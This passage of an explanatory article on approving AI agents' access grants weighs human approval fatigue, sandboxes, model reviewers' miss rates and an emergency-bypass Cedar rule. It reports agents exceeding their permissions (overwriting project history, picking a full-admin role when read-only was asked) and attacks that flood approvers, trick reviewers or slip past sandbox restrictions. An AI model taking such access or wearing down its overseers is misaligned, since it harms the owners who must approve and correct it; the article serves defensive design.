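Asking about only ten requests a day stops 36 harmful requests over the year instead of 15, with 95% fewer questions. It also blocks fewer harmless requests. If approvers wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless requests they see, it blocks one every two days, compared with ten a day when they are asked about everything.

The numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result:

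| Change to the example | Stopped per day, asking about all 200 | Stopped per day, asking about ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.144 |
| The ten include only 30% of the harmful requests | 0.06 | 0.048 |
| The company picks the ten at random | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| People notice 80% even when they read all 200 | 0.16 | 0.144 |
| People notice 30% even when they read only ten | 0.06 | 0.054 |

In general, asking about a selection stops more when

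*s* × *d*₁₀ > *d*₂₀₀

where *s* is the share of harmful requests in the selection, and the two *d*'s are the shares that people notice when they read ten and 200. With the original detection rates, the selection has to include more than 37.5% of the harmful requests.

That condition is the hardest to guarantee. An attacker who learns which requests reach Jonas will try to use ones that don't. The company should therefore choose which requests he reviews based on facts the agent can't change, such as the resource and the size of the grant, and never on the agent's description of the risk.

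The formula also assumes every harmful request does the same damage. If the harmful requests outside the selection each do more than 15 times as much damage as those inside it, asking about every request prevents more damage. The system should always ask a person about a grant that could ruin the company, even if such grants are rare.

The remaining 190 requests can't all go through unchecked either, because nobody reviews them and, in the example, they include one harmful request every 50 days. Each request for a grant must be covered by an automatic rule that the resource's owner has accepted.

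Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same trade-off in sessions of ten tasks, where every prompt made the approver more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the last case, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking. The researchers assumed the rate of fatigue, and other assumptions changed the ranking of the policies, so the small gap between 35% and 31% is a weak reason to prefer one policy over the other.

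Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
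|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The losses are high partly because two-thirds of the 125 test actions were dangerous. As Turan says, the advantage of asking about fewer actions follows directly from the assumption that people get tired. A company can't use the model to find out when Jonas gets tired.

A hostile agent can also deliberately tire the approver with harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, when the system asked the approver about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless requests were enough to get a malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it asked about only 26%, the attack failed until the agent had made about 100 harmless requests. Kodathala and colleagues limited their system to one open request per session and three per user, and locked the agent out after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of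 flooding the approver with requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%, so they are worth having but aren't enough.

A company can measure its approvers' detection rate instead of assuming one. It can occasionally put a realistic bad request in the queue, built so that approving it has no effect, and afterward tell the approver it was a test. If approvers catch 16 of 20 such requests, their true detection rate is probably between 58% and 92%. That range is wide, but even its low end is above 33%, the rate at which asking about ten requests in the example would stop no more bad ones than asking about all of them.

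### Ways to ask less

The company can first stop asking people about requests that always get the same answer. It can set a permission ceiling to block requests that everyone would refuse, and use automatic rules to approve those the owner would always accept.

A sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's actions can't affect anything important, removes many more. Of a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The reporting agent could work on a copy of the March invoices and then ask Jonas to apply the finished corrections. He would see each old and new amount instead of judging two hours of write access in advance. For small jobs, the agent may not need a grant at all.

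However, the sandbox has to work. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular personal agents and found that several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. In all four, the code that restricted access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could get around the file restrictions.

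Grouping requests also reduces interruptions. If the agent needs to read 12 of Jonas's tables to close the quarter, one screen with 12 rows is better than 12 prompts spread over an afternoon. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting a task. But one unsuitable table is easy to miss among 11 reasonable ones. Each group should contain only similar requests for one purpose, with unusual ones listed first, and Jonas should be able to refuse individual rows.

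Short pre-approved grants suit work that repeats, such as corrections made on the first three days of every month. They save the most questions when the pattern is stable. Because they do the most damage when the first approval was careless, Jonas should approve them when he has time to read them, not when an agent is waiting.

The company can also ask for approval less often when it can undo the effects of a grant. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could reverse the action. Two hours of write access to a table with a fresh backup is fairly safe because the company can restore the table. Read access to payroll is riskier because the company can't undo a disclosure.

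Another approach is to predict the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 66.9% accuracy without any of their earlier choices, and did better when given one to four of them. Such a model could select which requests to show Jonas first. It shouldn't replace his approval, because it would get about one decision in three wrong at that accuracy, and Jonas wouldn't have made the decision even when the prediction was correct.

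### What model reviewers get right and wrong

A model reviewer can check every request without getting tired. According to Anthropic, auto mode does this in two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about them more carefully.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions, share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes, share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
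| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Results from outside Anthropic vary widely. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test in which auto mode missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions. That test used deliberately ambiguous tasks and dates from April, before the improvements Anthropic reported in August. By then, the miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, had fallen from 12% to 7%. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of request tested.

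OpenAI's reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of sampled real requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent did more than the user wanted, and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. It typically refused seven of every 720 actions it reviewed. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of these refusals and stopped to ask the user after three, so users saw three prompts instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to trick the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

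In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. With an approval record, the model doesn't have to decide whether Jonas agreed, because the policy can check whether he approved this exact grant.

The model can then mainly check whether the request fits its purpose. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the change. One case doesn't show how reliably auto mode blocks such changes, but Jonas could easily have approved the same request if the screen had shown only the role's name.

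### Should a person decide every consequential grant?

The first argument for asking a person is that a model reviewer lacks the authority to accept the risk of a grant. Jonas is responsible for the billing table, and if the agent damages it, he has to explain why it had access. He may also know things that no system records, such as an audit starting tomorrow. Grants are also rare enough for people to handle. If 50 agents each need six grants a week, that is 60 requests per working day, or three for each of 20 owners.

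A person's name on the record doesn't show that they thought about the request. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking people less often may not be enough. This is a serious concern, but the testers were judging commands in someone else's project. Owners deciding about their own data might do better, and a company can check by sending them test requests that they should reject. If they catch only 15% of these, the company has to improve the screen or change the approvers before it can rely on the approvals.

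The case for automated review is that it catches more harmful requests, answers within seconds and works at night. In the numerical example, a model reviewer that checked all 200 requests and missed 17% of the harmful ones would stop 0.166 harmful requests a day, more than the 0.144 that people stop by reading ten requests. With a miss rate of 81%, it would stop 0.038. The company can't know which miss rate is closer for its own grants until it tests the reviewer on them.

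An attacker can also try thousands of phrasings against a copy of the same model, and a phrasing that succeeds may work at every company that uses the model. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even a model that never made a mistake would need the owner's prior consent to approve grants.

It seems best to use the model to reject requests but not to approve them. It checks every grant request and rejects those that don't fit their stated purpose, and a person decides the consequential ones that remain. If the model misses 17% of the harmful requests among the ten and Jonas misses 20%, about 3% get past both, provided their mistakes are independent. They may not be, since Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode had missed. Jonas adds most when the question on his screen is about something the model can't determine,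 such as whether the agent still needs this access today. The screen also shouldn't show that the request passed the model's check until he has answered.

For minor grants, an owner can accept the model's decisions in advance, as with any other automatic rule. The owner should specify which grants the acceptance covers and set a fixed end date, so that they review the error rate before renewing it.

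### Bypassing approval in an emergency

Suppose the billing system starts charging customers twice at 2 a.m., and neither Jonas nor his backup answers. Waiting until morning could lead to thousands of wrong charges. The company needs a faster procedure and must decide beforehand who may use it.

The on-call engineer should first do whatever she can under her own account, such as stopping the payment run. This gives no agent any new access. It also still works if the approval service is what failed. She may then want the reporting agent to reverse 4,000 charges, which would take too long by hand. For that, the company can name a few emergency approvers for each important table. In the Cedar rule for billing, the ownership check (condition 4) would become:

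```cedar
(context.approval.approver == resource.owner ||
 (context.approval.emergency &&
  resource.emergencyApprovers.contains(
      context.approval.approver)))                      // 4
```

The schema has to declare both new fields as required. The trusted component sets `emergency`, because agents shouldn't be the ones to judge urgency.

The other seven conditions still apply. In particular, the engineer who gives the agent the task can't also approve its access, so a company with one person on call at night needs a second person the engineer can wake. If the company can't provide one, the engineer should work without the agent. The permission ceiling also stays in place. Auto mode similarly never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

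One hour seems a reasonable maximum for the emergency grant, since most urgent repairs either finish in that time or turn out to need more people. An agent making one write per second could still make 3,600 changes in an hour, so the grant should cover only reversals of charges made that night. It should end automatically, and extending it for a second hour should require a different emergency approver.

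The system should notify Jonas and the security team as soon as the grant takes effect. On the next working day, Jonas gets a list of the reversed charges and decides which to keep. If he doesn't finish the review within a few days, it should go to his manager. Someone also has to remove any keys or scheduled jobs the agent created.

Jonas may conclude he would have refused. If the engineer acted reasonably on what she knew at 2 a.m., correcting the instructions is more useful than punishing her, which would only make the next person hesitate. If people use the procedure every week, the ordinary approvals are probably too slow, and the company should add backup approvers or move some of those grants into the automatic class.
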